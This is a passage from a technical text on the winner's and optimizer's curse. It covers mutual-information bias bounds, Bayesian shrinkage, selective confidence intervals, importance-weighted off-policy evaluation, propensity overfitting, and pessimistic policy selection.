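The formula σ√(2 ln N) assumes the worst about how the choice depends on the errors. Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, replaced ln N with the mutual information I between the identity of the chosen policy and the list of all the estimates. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and it is zero when the two are independent. If each estimate is unbiased with errors no more spread out than normal errors of standard deviation σ, then

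|E[V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]| ≤ σ√(2I).

To derive this, let pᵢ be the probability of choosing policy i, and let Δᵢ be the average overestimate of policy i on the datasets where it is chosen. I equals the average, over the possible choices, of the KL divergence between the distribution of the estimates given that choice and their ordinary distribution. Looking at only the estimate of the chosen policy can't increase this divergence. The entropy inequality from the previous section, applied to f = λ(V̂ᵢ − Vᵢ), shows that the remaining divergence for policy i is at least λΔᵢ − λ²σ²/2. The best λ is Δᵢ/σ², which makes this Δᵢ²/(2σ²). Averaging over the choices gives

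2σ²I ≥ Σ pᵢΔᵢ² ≥ (Σ pᵢΔᵢ)²,

and Σ pᵢΔᵢ is the bias of the winner.

The derivation holds for any way of making the choice. Whether someone selects the highest score, runs a training algorithm or looks over some charts, the method affects the bound only through I. Russo and Zou illustrate this with two scientists who study weight loss and gene activity. Alice decides in advance which of three weight changes to study, then reports the most strongly correlated of 2,000 genes. Bob looks at plots first, picks a weight change that seems interesting, discards half the genes and reports the best of the rest. Bob's procedure would be hard to write as a formula, but he could only have reported one of 6,000 correlations, so I is at most ln 6,000 and his bias is at most 4.17σ, compared with a limit of 3.90σ for Alice.

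The mutual information I can be far below ln N when one policy is clearly the best. Suppose that policy wins on 99% of datasets and 999 others split the remaining 1% equally. Then I is about 0.125, and the limit on average disappointment drops from 3.72σ to 0.50σ. Average regret can't exceed average disappointment, so it is also at most 0.50σ, even though the largest error among the 1,000 estimates may be above 3σ. Russo and Zou simulated a similar case, in which one of 1,000 estimates had a higher true value than the rest, and the bias fell as that value rose.

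Randomness in the choice also lowers I. Picking at random from the ten highest of 1,000 scores, instead of taking the top one, reduces the limit from 3.72σ to 3.03σ. Russo and Zou proved that when an analyst chooses each of k questions based on earlier answers, adding suitable noise to the answers lowers the average error from the order √(k/n) given earlier to k^(1/4)/√n.

The bound can also be loose. If a rule uses one estimate only to decide which of the others to report, I may be as large as the logarithm of the number of others, yet there is no bias if the estimates are independent. A more serious problem is that I is usually unknown for a complicated optimizer. We can guarantee only that I is at most ln N, which was 541,000 for the class of 50-token replies in the previous section. With σ = 0.005, the bound is then 5.2, the same useless figure that the union bound gave.

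### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy was to adjust the estimates before choosing. The decision maker states a prior distribution for the true values and a model of the estimation error, combines them with the data by Bayes' rule, and ranks the options by their posterior means, the average true values given the data. In the normal model, true values have mean m and standard deviation τ, and policy i's estimate has noise with standard deviation σᵢ. The posterior mean is

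m + wᵢ(V̂ᵢ − m), where wᵢ = τ²/(τ² + σᵢ²).

If m = 0.50, τ = 0.04 and σ = 0.03, the weight is 0.0016/0.0025 = 0.64, so an estimate of 0.60 shrinks to 0.564.

Using posterior means removes the curse because they condition on the data the decision maker has. An unbiased estimate is right on average when the true value is held fixed and the data vary, but the decision maker has one fixed dataset and does not know the true value. The posterior mean is the average true value given that dataset. The same data determine which policy wins, so learning the winner's identity adds no information. Under the stated model, the winner's posterior mean is therefore right on average for any number of candidates.

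When every estimate has the same noise and the same prior, every w is equal. Shrinkage then lowers the forecast for the winning policy but does not change the ranking of the policies. Eliasson and Fosgerau make this point about governments that add a standard percentage to all cost estimates. The total budget becomes more realistic, but a government that selects a fixed number of projects still chooses the same ones.

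Shrinkage can change the ranking when the candidates' scores have different noise levels. Suppose policy A scores 0.60 with σ = 0.03, and policy B scores 0.62 with σ = 0.08. B's weight is only 0.2, so its posterior mean is 0.524, against 0.564 for A. B would have to score above 0.82 to overtake A. Different priors can also reverse a ranking. If B were measured as precisely as A but came from a group that averages 0.45, its 0.62 would shrink to 0.559, and A would still rank slightly higher. Even when the candidates have equal noise, shrinkage can change the decision if one option is an existing policy whose value is well known. An existing policy known to be worth 0.58 looks worse than A when compared with A's raw score of 0.60, but better when compared with A's posterior mean of 0.564.

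A commenter on Muehlhauser's essay gives an example in which ignoring unequal noise leads to a worse choice. Nine boxes hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and range from 36 to 60. A tenth box holds 50 coins and is labeled correctly. Someone who takes the box with the highest label expects 60 coins and gets 45, five fewer than the tenth box holds.

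### Whether a correct posterior replaces a uniform guarantee

The Bayesian argument for doing without uniform guarantees depends on the prior and the error model being correct. If they are, the policy with the highest posterior mean has the highest expected true value of any choice based on the data, and its forecast is unbiased. Both results hold for a policy class of any size, so there are no failure probabilities to add up and a larger class needs no extra correction.

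The argument is valid, but its guarantee is an average over true values drawn from the prior, whereas a uniform guarantee holds for any true values. The difference matters when the prior is wrong. Suppose the analyst uses τ = 0.04 as before, but the true values vary only half as much, with τ = 0.02. The correct weight is then 0.31 instead of 0.64. In a search over 1,000 policies, the winner scores 0.617 on average, the analyst's forecast for it is 0.575, and its true value is 0.536. With a million policies, the forecast is 0.612 and the true value is 0.554. The remaining overestimate grows from 0.039 to 0.058, so the same mistake in the prior causes a larger error when the search covers more policies.

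An analyst with 1,000 scores could notice this mistake, since the scores would have a standard deviation of 0.036 instead of the 0.050 the model predicts. Empirical Bayes methods use this idea to estimate the prior from the scores. But the spread of the scores depends only on τ² + σ², so a spread of 0.050 fits τ = 0.04 with σ = 0.03 as well as it fits τ = 0.03 with σ = 0.04. The weight is 0.64 in the first case and 0.36 in the second. Scoring each policy again on fresh prompts would show how much of the spread is sampling noise, but it would not reveal a reward model's fixed errors.

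The shape of the distributions matters too. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019) examined empirical Bayes estimates of how much different neighborhoods help children move up the income scale. Such estimates usually assume a normal prior. Andrews and colleagues explain that the method corrects the curse if the true effects follow the assumed prior, but not in general otherwise. In simulations based on real data for the 50 largest US commuting zones, the empirical Bayes adjustment reduced but did not eliminate the bias for the top-ranked neighborhoods.

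Using the wrong error model can be worse. Suppose estimates are exact 99% of the time and off by 0.30 in either direction the other 1%. Their errors have a standard deviation of 0.03, just as in the normal example. If a policy worth 0.55 is overrated, it scores 0.85. The normal formula shrinks this to 0.724, which is still 0.17 too high and keeps the policy ahead of one that scores 0.60. Under the correct error model, a score of 0.85 almost certainly means a true value of 0.55, because a true value of 0.85 would be nearly nine standard deviations above the prior mean. The correct posterior therefore ranks the policy scoring 0.60 first, even though both estimates have the same noise distribution.

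So a correct posterior makes a uniform guarantee unnecessary for choosing well on average, but relying on it requires knowing that it is correct, especially in the tails, where a search finds its winners. A bad Bayesian prior makes the forecast wrong, and the formula does not show the error, whereas a bad choice of Q makes a PAC-Bayes bound loose but still valid.

### Confidence intervals for the winner

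Statisticians have also developed corrections that need no prior over true values. Andrews and colleagues condition on which option won. With two options and independent normal noise, the winner's estimate must exceed the runner-up's, so, given the runner-up's estimate, it follows a normal distribution cut off below that point. Their corrected estimate is the true value that would make the observed score the median of this cut-off distribution. If σ = 1 and the winner scores 2.0, the correction depends heavily on the margin of victory:

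- With a runner-up at 0, the corrected estimate is 1.97.
- With a runner-up at 1.5, it is 0.93.
- With a runner-up at 1.9, it is about −4.8.

An option that wins by a wide margin needs almost no correction, since it would have won anyway. A narrow win is weak evidence that an option is good, because a poor option that gets past the cutoff by luck usually does so by a small margin.

The same calculation with other quantiles gives a confidence interval. Among the datasets on which a particular option wins, a 95% interval contains that option's true value at least 95% of the time. In data from an experiment on matching charitable donations, Andrews and colleagues found that the corrected estimate for the best-performing offer was below the lower end of the conventional confidence interval. Intervals with this conditional guarantee can be very wide, and Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible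 Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, cite a proof that the standard ones have infinite expected length. Andrews and colleagues' hybrid intervals limit the length by combining the conditional calculation with a simultaneous interval, but they guarantee coverage only on average over the possible winners.

Zrnic and Fithian's method, the zoom correction, starts from a uniform guarantee and narrows the winner's margin. It builds a region that contains all the true values at once with 95% probability, then takes the winner's range from that region. The region allows wide errors for options far below the best, which are unlikely to win, so nearly all of the 5% failure chance is left for options close to the best. With 1,000 options and normal noise, an ordinary union bound gives every option a margin of 4.06σ. The zoom correction's margin approaches 1.96σ, the usual margin for a single option,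 as the winner's lead grows. The method works under any dependence between the errors, provided the analyst has a valid error bound for each option separately.

The zoom correction's guarantee is an average over the options that might have won. The true value of an option that wins on only 2% of datasets could fall outside its interval every time it wins, and overall coverage could still be 95%. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which the correction had the promised coverage on average but not for the particular winner. An analyst who makes a claim about drug A because it won the trial needs a guarantee conditional on that win, though the average guarantee may be enough for a claim about whichever drug wins.

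Bakshi and colleagues obtain shorter conditional intervals by adding randomness to the selection. Their rule chooses each option with probability proportional to an exponential of its score, so the top scorer usually wins but not always. In their simulation, standard conditional intervals were about six times as long as theirs, and the options their rule selected scored almost as high as the true top scorers. Using half the data to choose and the other half to estimate also gave valid intervals, but it made noticeably worse selections. *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026) likewise found that randomized methods had the lowest errors when the true effects were near zero, where the classical estimate was heavily biased.

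None of these intervals makes the original choice better. Andrews and colleagues take the selection rule as given and aim to evaluate the option it recommends. When the rule is to take the highest score, regret is the same with or without the correction. A developer who sees a low or very wide interval might decide not to deploy the winner, but the interval doesn't identify the best policy. If the developer then picks a different policy because of the corrected figures, the conditional guarantee no longer applies, because its calculation depends on the original rule. A simultaneous region would still cover the new choice.

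## Estimating a new policy from another policy's data

People often have to decide whether to adopt a new policy without running it first. A hospital or an advertiser, for example, may have only records of what an older policy did. Estimating the new policy's value from these records is called off-policy evaluation. Each record holds a context x (such as a patient or a website visitor), the action a that the old policy took, and the reward r that followed. The old policy, or logging policy, takes action a in context x with probability μ(a|x). The records don't include the rewards that other actions would have produced.

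### Importance weighting

The standard correction gives a record more weight when the new policy is more likely than the old one to take the logged action:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ wᵢrᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ|xᵢ)/μ(aᵢ|xᵢ).

For a policy fixed in advance, this estimate is unbiased. Write r(x, a) for the average reward of action a in context x. The average of w·r over the logging policy's choices in that context is

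Σₐ μ(a|x) · (π(a|x)/μ(a|x)) · r(x, a) = Σₐ π(a|x) · r(x, a),

which is what π would earn there. Averaging over contexts gives V(π). The cancellation works only if μ(a|x) is positive wherever π(a|x) is. Otherwise some of the new policy's actions drop out of the sum, and Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, show that the estimate is then too low on average, provided rewards are never negative.

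The formula contains no model of the rewards, so a wrong model can't bias it, but its variance can be high. Suppose μ picks uniformly among 100 actions, π always picks the same one, and every reward is a fair coin flip worth 0 or 1. The weight is 100 on one record in 100 and 0 on the rest, so w·r equals 100 with probability 1/200 and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 0.5, which matches π's expected reward, but its variance is 100²/200 − 0.25 = 49.75. Rewards from running π directly would have a variance of 0.25, so the logs must be 199 times as large to give the same precision.

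The problem is much worse for sequences of decisions, because the weight for a sequence is the product of the ratios at each step. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 logged actions, the weight is 2^20, or about a million. Thomas and colleagues measured this on Mountain Car, a standard simulated driving problem, with 20 steps per sequence. The largest possible weighted return was above a billion, but the largest among 100,000 simulated sequences was about 316, and the average was 0.191.

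### Coin flips that look like skill

Now suppose an optimizer chooses the policy. The 100 actions, uniform logging and coin-flip rewards stay the same, and there are 10,000 records, each with a different context. Every policy has an expected reward of 0.5. A policy fixed in advance, such as "always take action 7", matches the logged action in about 100 records, about 50 of which have a reward of 1. Its estimate is about 100 × 50/10,000 = 0.5, with a standard error of 0.07.

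The optimizer can instead pick the policy that repeats every logged action that paid off and does something else wherever the logged action failed. About 5,000 records paid off, and each has a weight of 100, so the estimate is

100 × 5,000/10,000 = 50.

The estimate of 50 is 100 times the true value and 50 times the highest possible reward. It would still be 50 with a million records, each from a new context. The estimator is unbiased for any fixed policy, but that guarantee doesn't cover this policy, which was built from the same coin flips used to evaluate it.

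Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, gave the original version of this example and named the effect propensity overfitting ("propensity" means the logging probability). Their version has k possible inputs and k possible actions. The action that matches the input earns 2, and any other earns 1. If no input appears twice in the logs, a policy that memorizes the logged actions has an estimated value of at least k, although it earns only about 1 on those inputs. The best policy's estimate stays close to its true value of 2, so the optimizer almost always picks the memorizing policy, and the search here causes regret as well as disappointment.

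A score of 50 is impossible, so it would alert an analyst. With two actions instead of 100, the same policy would score 1.0, which is believable but wrong by a factor of two. *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (2020) distinguishes this failure from the high variance of rare actions. The paper explains that a class flexible enough to fit each record separately contains a best-scoring policy that doesn't depend on the size of the weights. Its theory suggests that regret gets worse as logging becomes more uniform, even though uniform logging can reduce the variance of the weights.

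The average weight is a useful diagnostic because its expected value is 1 for any fixed policy, by the same cancellation as before with every reward set to 1. The policy that copies the winning actions has an average weight of about 50. *Advantage Matching* (2026) reports average weights that drift away from 1 while a language model learns to reason, and attributes the drift to a mismatch between the model being trained and the one that produced the samples. But a mismatch alone would leave a fixed policy's expected weight at 1, so the drift also suggests that the sample is missing rare, heavily weighted responses or that the policy was fitted to the sample.

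Swaminathan and Joachims proposed dividing by the total weight:

V̂_SN(π) = Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

This self-normalized estimate is a weighted average of observed rewards, so it always falls within their range. It is slightly biased for a fixed policy, but the bias vanishes as the logs grow. In the coin-flip example, a policy that repeats every logged action now gets the correct score of about 0.5. The policy that repeats only the winning actions scores 1, because every record it matches has a reward of 1.

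Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill (2022), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions*, describe how this remaining error could mislead a hospital. A policy can raise its score by treating the sickest patients in ways that don't appear in the records. Those patients then get zero weight, and the estimate becomes an average over healthier ones, even though the policy would have to treat the sickest patients too.

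### A lower bound for one policy

Someone deciding whether to replace a working policy needs to know how bad the new one could be. For a policy π fixed in advance, Thomas and colleagues compute a lower bound L(π) that exceeds the policy's value V(π) with probability at most δ. Hoeffding's inequality gives such a bound, but its margin is proportional to the largest possible weighted return. For the Mountain Car data, it gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000 on a value known to lie between 0 and 1.

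They instead replace any weighted return above a threshold c with c. Because returns are never negative, this can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on V(π). If Y is the capped return, Ȳ its average and s² its sample variance, the bound is

L(π) = Ȳ − √(2s²·ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

A high threshold makes the last term large, and a low one removes too much of the real return. The best threshold for the Mountain Car data was around 100, which makes the last term about 0.009. The 95% lower bound rose to 0.154, reasonably close to the sample average of 0.191. The threshold must not depend on the records used to compute the bound, so Thomas and colleagues choose it using one-twentieth of the data and compute L(π) from the rest.

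They also tried the method on a simulator of website visitors, fitted to data from a Fortune 50 company. The old advertising policy averaged about 0.0765 clicks per sequence of 20 decisions, and the new one about 0.086. With 2 million logged sequences, the 95% lower bound on the new policy was 0.077, just enough to establish an improvement. With 5 million, the bound rose to 0.0803. The website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so the company could realistically collect this much data, though most hospitals could not.

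### Choosing on one part of the data and testing on the rest

L(π) is a per-policy bound, so searching for the policy with the highest L(π) would invalidate it. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) point out in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* that testing even two candidates on the same data can raise the chance of approving a bad policy to as much as 2δ. They therefore search for a single candidate π̂ using one-fifth of the records, then compute L(π̂) from the other four-fifths. If L(π̂) is at least a baseline chosen by the user, usually the old policy's performance, the algorithm returns π̂. Otherwise it returns no policy.

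As the first section explained, a policy chosen without the test records counts as fixed with respect to them. The per-policy bound therefore applies for each possible set of search data D₁, and averaging over D₁ gives

Pr(L(π̂) > V(π̂)) = E[ Pr(L(π̂) > V(π̂) | D₁) ] ≤ δ.

The margin doesn't depend on the size of the policy class or the search algorithm, even if the search covers infinitely many policies. On 10,000 records with new contexts, the policy that copied winning coin flips would match about 100 and score about 0.5.

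A candidate that merely fits noise in D₁ will usually fail the test. To reduce this problem, Thomas and colleagues search only among mixtures of the old policy and a new one, and use cross-validation inside D₁ to set how far the mixture may move. On Mountain Car, this cut the data needed for a safe improvement from 900 sequences to 400. They found improvements with as few as 50 sequences when they replaced L(π) with a bootstrap, which approximates the sampling distribution by resampling the records, but its error rate can exceed δ. In their three simulated problems, bad policies passed less than 0.6% of the time, when 5% was allowed. A policy that passes is guaranteed only to meet the baseline, so its regret could still be large.

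A team that fails the test will usually want to try again. Across k tests, each with error probability δ, the chance of approving at least one bad policy is at most min(1, kδ). *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original article, which printed 2δ instead of kδ. With δ = 0.05, this bound reaches 1 at 20 tests. If the tests were independent, the chance would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, but Thomas notes that they share search data and leaves open whether the formula for independent tests still holds. To keep the bound at 5% over 20 tests, each test must use δ = 0.0025, which widens the variance part of the margin by about 35%.

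The kδ limit also assumes that no test result or test record influences a later candidate. Thomas and colleagues propose an algorithm, Daedalus, that discards its test data whenever it approves a policy, and a variant that keeps the data. The variant uses old test records to help choose the next candidate and the policy that collects new data, then uses the same records to help test that candidate. As a result, the weighted returns may be biased. They still recommend the variant because they expect the bias to be small and the gain from a growing test set to be large. Their low error rates support that judgment for those three simulations, but no theorem covers a long series of such tests.

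Fresh records don't help much if the estimate leaves out the cases that matter. Suppose a test set includes 500 very sick patients, and the candidate policy gives them a treatment that the old policy gave to one such patient in 1,000. There is a 61% chance that none of the 500 received it. The self-normalized estimate is then an average over the other patients, just as it was during the search. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that splitting the data is generally insufficient, and their experiments produced inflated estimates even with a penalty on variance. Their own method allows only actions that appear in the records of similar patients. The lower bound L(π) does not divide by the total weight, so it counts the missing patients as zeros. Because returns are never negative, this makes the bound too low rather than too high.

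Splitting also leaves less data for each task. *High-Dimensional Off-Policy Evaluation without Sample Splitting using an Onsager Correction* (2026) uses the same records to fit reward models and to assess them, with a correction for the reuse. It proves that the largest assessment error across a fixed list of stages in the fitting process goes to zero as the sample grows. This guarantee is uniform only over that list, and because it holds only in the large-sample limit, it gives no error margin for a particular dataset.

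### Penalizing policies the data cover poorly

The alternative to a held-out test is a bound that covers the whole class, so that an optimizer can use all the records. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, prove one for weights clipped at a maximum M. For rewards between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in the class satisfies

V(π) ≥ V̂_M(π) − √(18·s²(π)·Q/n) − 15MQ/(n − 1).

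V̂_M(π) is the importance-weighted estimate with clipped weights, and s²(π) is the sample variance of its terms. Q equals ln(10𝒩/δ), where 𝒩 measures the size of the policy class. It is the number of representatives needed to approximate every policy's clipped terms on any 2n records. For a list of 1,000 policies, 𝒩 is at most 1,000, and Q is about 12.2 at δ = 0.05.

The middle term differs from policy to policy, unlike the margin in the simple union bound. With a million records from the coin-flip example, the logging policy has weights of 1 and a variance of 0.25, so its middle term is 0.007. A policy that always takes one particular action has a variance of about 50 and a middle term of 0.10. With M = 100, the last term is 0.018 for both. An optimizer that uses this bound therefore chooses the second policy only if its estimate is much higher.

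Counterfactual risk minimization turns the bound into a training objective:

choose the π that maximizes V̂_M(π) − λ·√(s²(π)/n).

The last term of the bound is the same for every policy, so dropping it doesn't affect the ranking. The constant λ replaces √(18Q), and Swaminathan and Joachims tune it on validation data because the theoretical value is usually too conservative to be useful. As a result, the theorem's guarantee no longer applies to the trained policy.

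The penalty can also be zero for the policies that most need it. Suppose every action always has a reward of 1, so every policy has a value of 1, and a policy repeats all 10,000 logged actions. Each weighted reward is 100, so the estimate is 100, while the sample variance and the penalty are both zero. The theorem still holds because of the term that the objective leaves out. A policy class that can memorize any set of records has a Q above 13,000 here, which makes the last term larger than 2,000 and the bound vacuous. In their paper on self-normalization, Swaminathan and Joachims acknowledge that propensity overfitting also distorts the variance estimate.

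Their experiments compare the penalty with self-normalization. They took four datasets with known labels and let a weak classifier choose labels for each item. The learners saw only how many of the chosen labels were wrong. The dataset called TMC has 22 yes-or-no labels per item, and the average errors on new items were:

| Policy | Wrong labels per item |
|---|---|
| Logging policy | 3.44 |
| Variance penalty only | 2.15 |
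| Self-normalization only | 3.61 |
| Both | 2.07 |
| Training on the full labels | 1.19 |

Without the variance penalty, the learned policy did worse than the policy that produced the logs. On the other three datasets, the penalty made little difference once the estimate was self-normalized. The method with only the variance penalty was also sensitive to how the losses were coded. When the researchers added a constant to make every loss positive, a policy could get a perfect estimate by avoiding all the logged choices. On TMC, the average weight fell to 0.000 and errors rose to 17.3 of 22 labels, worse than random guessing. With self-normalization, errors stayed at 2.08.

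Later work reduced the problems caused by rare actions. According to *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right* (Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini, 2023), the guarantees for counterfactual risk minimization and one of its successors require the logging policy to take every action with at least some minimum probability in every context, so excluding a single action makes those bounds meaningless. Gabbianelli and colleagues add a small constant γ to the denominator of each weight, which keeps the weight below 1/γ. Since the weighted rewards are nonnegative, extreme errors can only be overestimates. They bound overestimates and underestimates separately and obtain a regret bound without the minimum-probability condition. *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues, 2024) instead compresses large weights logarithmically,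 which gives a provably tighter bound than competing methods of the same type.

### Evaluating every policy in a sequential problem

Importance weights grow exponentially with the number of steps. Yin and colleagues avoid this by assuming more about the environment. Each episode has H steps. At each step the system is in one of S states, the policy takes one of A actions, and the next state depends only on the current step, state and action. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, so values lie between 0 and H. The evaluator estimates the transition probabilities and average rewards by counting, then calculates what any policy would earn in the estimated model.

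The amount of data needed depends on d_m, the smallest nonzero probability that the logging policy reaches a particular state at a particular step and takes a particular action there. In n episodes, the rarest such combination of step, state and action appears about n·d_m times. With S states and A actions, if the logging policy has a nonzero chance of taking every action in every state at some step, d_m is at most 1/(SA), because the SA probabilities for that step add up to 1.

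Yin and colleagues derive the number of episodes needed for an error of at most ε, both for one fixed policy and for three policy classes. The table leaves out constants and logarithms. The last column uses H = 10, S = 100, A = 5, ε = 0.5 and the largest possible d_m, 1/500.

| Policies covered | Order of episodes needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed policy | H²/(d_m ε²) | 200,000 |
| All policies, including randomized ones | H⁴S/(d_m ε²) | 2 billion |
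| All deterministic policies | H³S/(d_m ε²) | 200 million |
| Policies near the empirical optimum | H³/(d_m ε²) | 2 million |

Covering all deterministic policies instead of one multiplies the data requirement by H³S/H² = HS, which is 1,000 in the example. This factor comes from the union bound, under which the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of policies. A deterministic policy specifies one of A actions for each of the HS combinations of step and state, so there are A^(HS) policies, and the logarithm of that number is HS·ln A. With five actions, the requirement rises only a thousandfold even though there are about 10^699 policies.

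The larger figure for randomized policies comes from the method of proof and can be improved. A policy that picks its actions at random at each step is equivalent to one that draws an action for every step and state before the episode begins, since no step occurs twice. Its true value is therefore a weighted average of the true values of deterministic policies, and its estimated value is the average of their estimated values with the same weights. Its error can't exceed the largest error among those policies, so H³S episodes suffice for both deterministic and randomized policies. Yin and colleagues also give a version of the randomized bound without S, for failure probabilities δ below e^(−S). This version doesn't reduce the data needed, because it still contains ln(1/δ), which is larger than S for such δ.

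### Why a smaller class is enough for choosing well

The empirical optimum is the policy with the highest estimated value. The third class contains every policy whose estimated value, from each state at each step, is within √H/S of the empirical optimum's. This margin is 0.03 in the example, on a scale from 0 to 10, so the class is narrow. The class also depends on the data, which would ordinarily rule out a per-policy argument.

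The proof relies on the order in which planning works. The estimated value of a state at step t + 1 depends only on counts from that step onward, and the transition counts for step t are a separate part of the data. The empirical optimum's later values are therefore fixed with respect to the step t counts, much as a candidate chosen from search data is fixed with respect to test data. This lets Yin and colleagues bound the error at each step without counting policies. The other policies in the class have nearly the same estimated values, and the small differences don't change the order of the bound.

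This is enough to control regret, which depends only on the evaluator's errors for the best policy π⋆ and the chosen one. The best policy does not depend on the data, so the fixed-policy bound covers it. The chosen policy is in the third class. Any planning method that gets close enough to the empirical optimum therefore needs on the order of H³/(d_m ε²) episodes. In the example, this is only ten times as many as evaluating a single policy needs.

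No method can improve on that order. Yin and colleagues construct a family of problems in which finding a policy within ε of the best requires at least a constant times H³/(d_m ε²) episodes. The same lower bound applies to uniform evaluation, because an evaluator that is accurate for every deterministic policy can be used to find such a policy without more episodes. In their simulation with two states, two actions and 2,048 episodes, the error for a fixed policy grew like H and the regret of the planned policy grew like H^1.5, as the theory predicts. Because it used only two states, the simulation could not test how the number of episodes needed depends on S.

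The lower limit left open whether covering all policies requires a factor of S more episodes. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved that it does for methods that estimate a transition model, when transition probabilities stay the same from step to step. These methods need at least on the order of H²S/(d_m ε²) episodes to evaluate all deterministic policies.

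Suppose the first action in a two-step problem leads to one of S = 100 equally likely states, and the logs contain 10,000 such transitions. In each state, one action earns 1 and another earns 0. If a policy takes the rewarded action only in states that are overrepresented in the logs, the evaluator overestimates its value by the sum of those states' excess frequencies, about 0.04 on average. For a policy fixed in advance that collects the reward in half of the states, the standard error is only 0.005. The ratio of the two errors grows as √S, so reducing the first to the size of the second takes on the order of S times as much data.

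An optimizer would never choose that overrated policy, because its estimated value is about 0.54, while collecting the reward everywhere has an estimated value of 1. The class does contain policies with large errors, but they rank far from the top. Accordingly, Yin and Wang find that the factor of S disappears near the empirical optimum, where H²/(d_m ε²) episodes suffice when transitions don't change over time. This is fewer by a factor of H than in the earlier result, which allowed transitions to differ at each step. They also show that finding a good policy for each of K reward functions from the same logs multiplies the number of episodes required by only about ln K. Doing so for every possible reward function brings back the factor of S.

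### Data on every reachable state

All these bounds for sequential problems require the logging policy to reach every state that some policy could reach. For uniform evaluation, this condition can't be removed. Suppose a policy can reach a state that never appears in the logs, and two environments are identical except that visiting this state earns 0 in one and 1 in the other. The logs have the same distribution in both, so an evaluator can't distinguish them, but the policy's value differs between them by the probability that it reaches the state. If that probability is 0.8, any estimate is off by at least 0.4 in one of the two environments, however many episodes the logs contain. The same argument applies to an action that the logging policy never takes.

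Rare states increase the number of episodes needed for the same reason. If the logging policy reaches some combination of state and action once in a million episodes, 1/d_m is at least a million. The bounds then require millions of episodes, even if every good policy avoids that state. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) calls this dependence all-policy concentrability, because the rate depends on whichever policy in the class the data cover worst. A guarantee about regret can instead depend on how well the data cover one good policy.

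The requirement is impossible to meet in practice for language models if each partial reply counts as a separate state. For the 50-token replies in the earlier example, the last step alone has 50,000^50 combinations of preceding text and next token. If the logging policy can produce all of them, d_m is below 10^(−234).

Evaluating policies can take much less data if the relevant policies are known before the data is collected. *Multiple-policy Evaluation via Density Estimation* (2024) presents a method that chooses the sampling distribution to suit a given list of K policies. When all K behave identically, the method needs on the order of H⁵/ε² episodes, regardless of the number of states S or actions A. In the worst case, it needs at most on the order of H⁵SA/ε². It requires the list in advance, but an optimizer produces its candidates only after seeing the data.

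## Choosing the policy with the best lower bound

Overrating a bad policy can lead a search to choose it, but underrating it does no harm. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) builds this difference into a bound on regret, which shows how a search can do well without accurate estimates for every policy.

### Why overestimates cost more

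The chosen policy π̂ scores at least as high as any other policy π, so

V(π⋆) − V(π̂) ≤ [V(π⋆) − V(π)] + [V(π) − V̂(π)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

This holds for every π, so we can use whichever π makes the first two brackets smallest. The last bracket is at most the largest overestimate in the class. Buckman and colleagues' Theorem 1 follows:

regret ≤ min over π of { [V(π⋆) − V(π)] + [V(π) − V̂(π)] } + max over π of { V̂(π) − V(π) }.

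The minimum is small if there is at least one good policy that the evaluator doesn't underrate by much, but the maximum is small only if the evaluator doesn't overrate any policy by much.

Suppose the best of 1,000 policies is worth 0.60 and the other 999 are worth 0.40. If the evaluator scores the best policy correctly and underrates all the others by 0.30, the search picks the best policy and regret is zero. If the evaluator instead overrates one of the 0.40 policies by 0.30 and scores the other 999 correctly, the search picks that policy, which scores 0.70, and regret is 0.20. Theorem 1 gives the exact regret in both cases. In the second case, the minimum is 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10 and the maximum is 0.30. The earlier bound, twice the largest error, gives 0.60 in both cases.

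Lowering every score by the same amount does not improve the guarantee, because the overestimation term falls by as much as the underestimation term rises. Buckman and colleagues call this "blind pessimism". A useful correction lowers a policy's score more when the evaluator has less information about that policy.

### A lower bound that holds for every policy

Suppose we have a lower bound L(π) ≤ V(π) for every policy in the class, and π̂ is now the policy with the highest L. Then

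V(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π⋆), and so V(π⋆) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π⋆) − L(π⋆).

Regret is at most the width of the lower bound at the best policy, and the widths at other policies don't affect this limit. The chosen policy is also worth at least its score L(π̂), so there is no optimizer's curse as long as the bounds hold.

The argument works with any policy π in place of π⋆, since V(π̂) ≥ L(π). If the data provide little information about the best policy, but a policy worth 0.02 less has a lower bound within 0.03 of its value, regret is at most 0.05. *Policy learning "without" overlap* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2022) uses the form L(π) = V̂(π) − R(π), where R(π) bounds the evaluator's error in either direction. The width at π⋆ is then at most 2R(π⋆).

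Buckman and colleagues illustrate the difference with 1,000 actions that each pay 0 or 1. The first pays 1 with probability 0.99 and has 10,000 trials in the data. The other 999 pay 1 with probability 0.01 and have one trial each. At least one of those single trials almost certainly paid 1, which gives that action a perfect average. The first action almost certainly paid 0 at least once, so a search for the highest average picks a bad action, whose expected payoff is 0.98 lower. With Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound at δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.023 for the first action and 2.3 for each of the others. The first action's lower bound is therefore about 0.97, while the others' are below zero.

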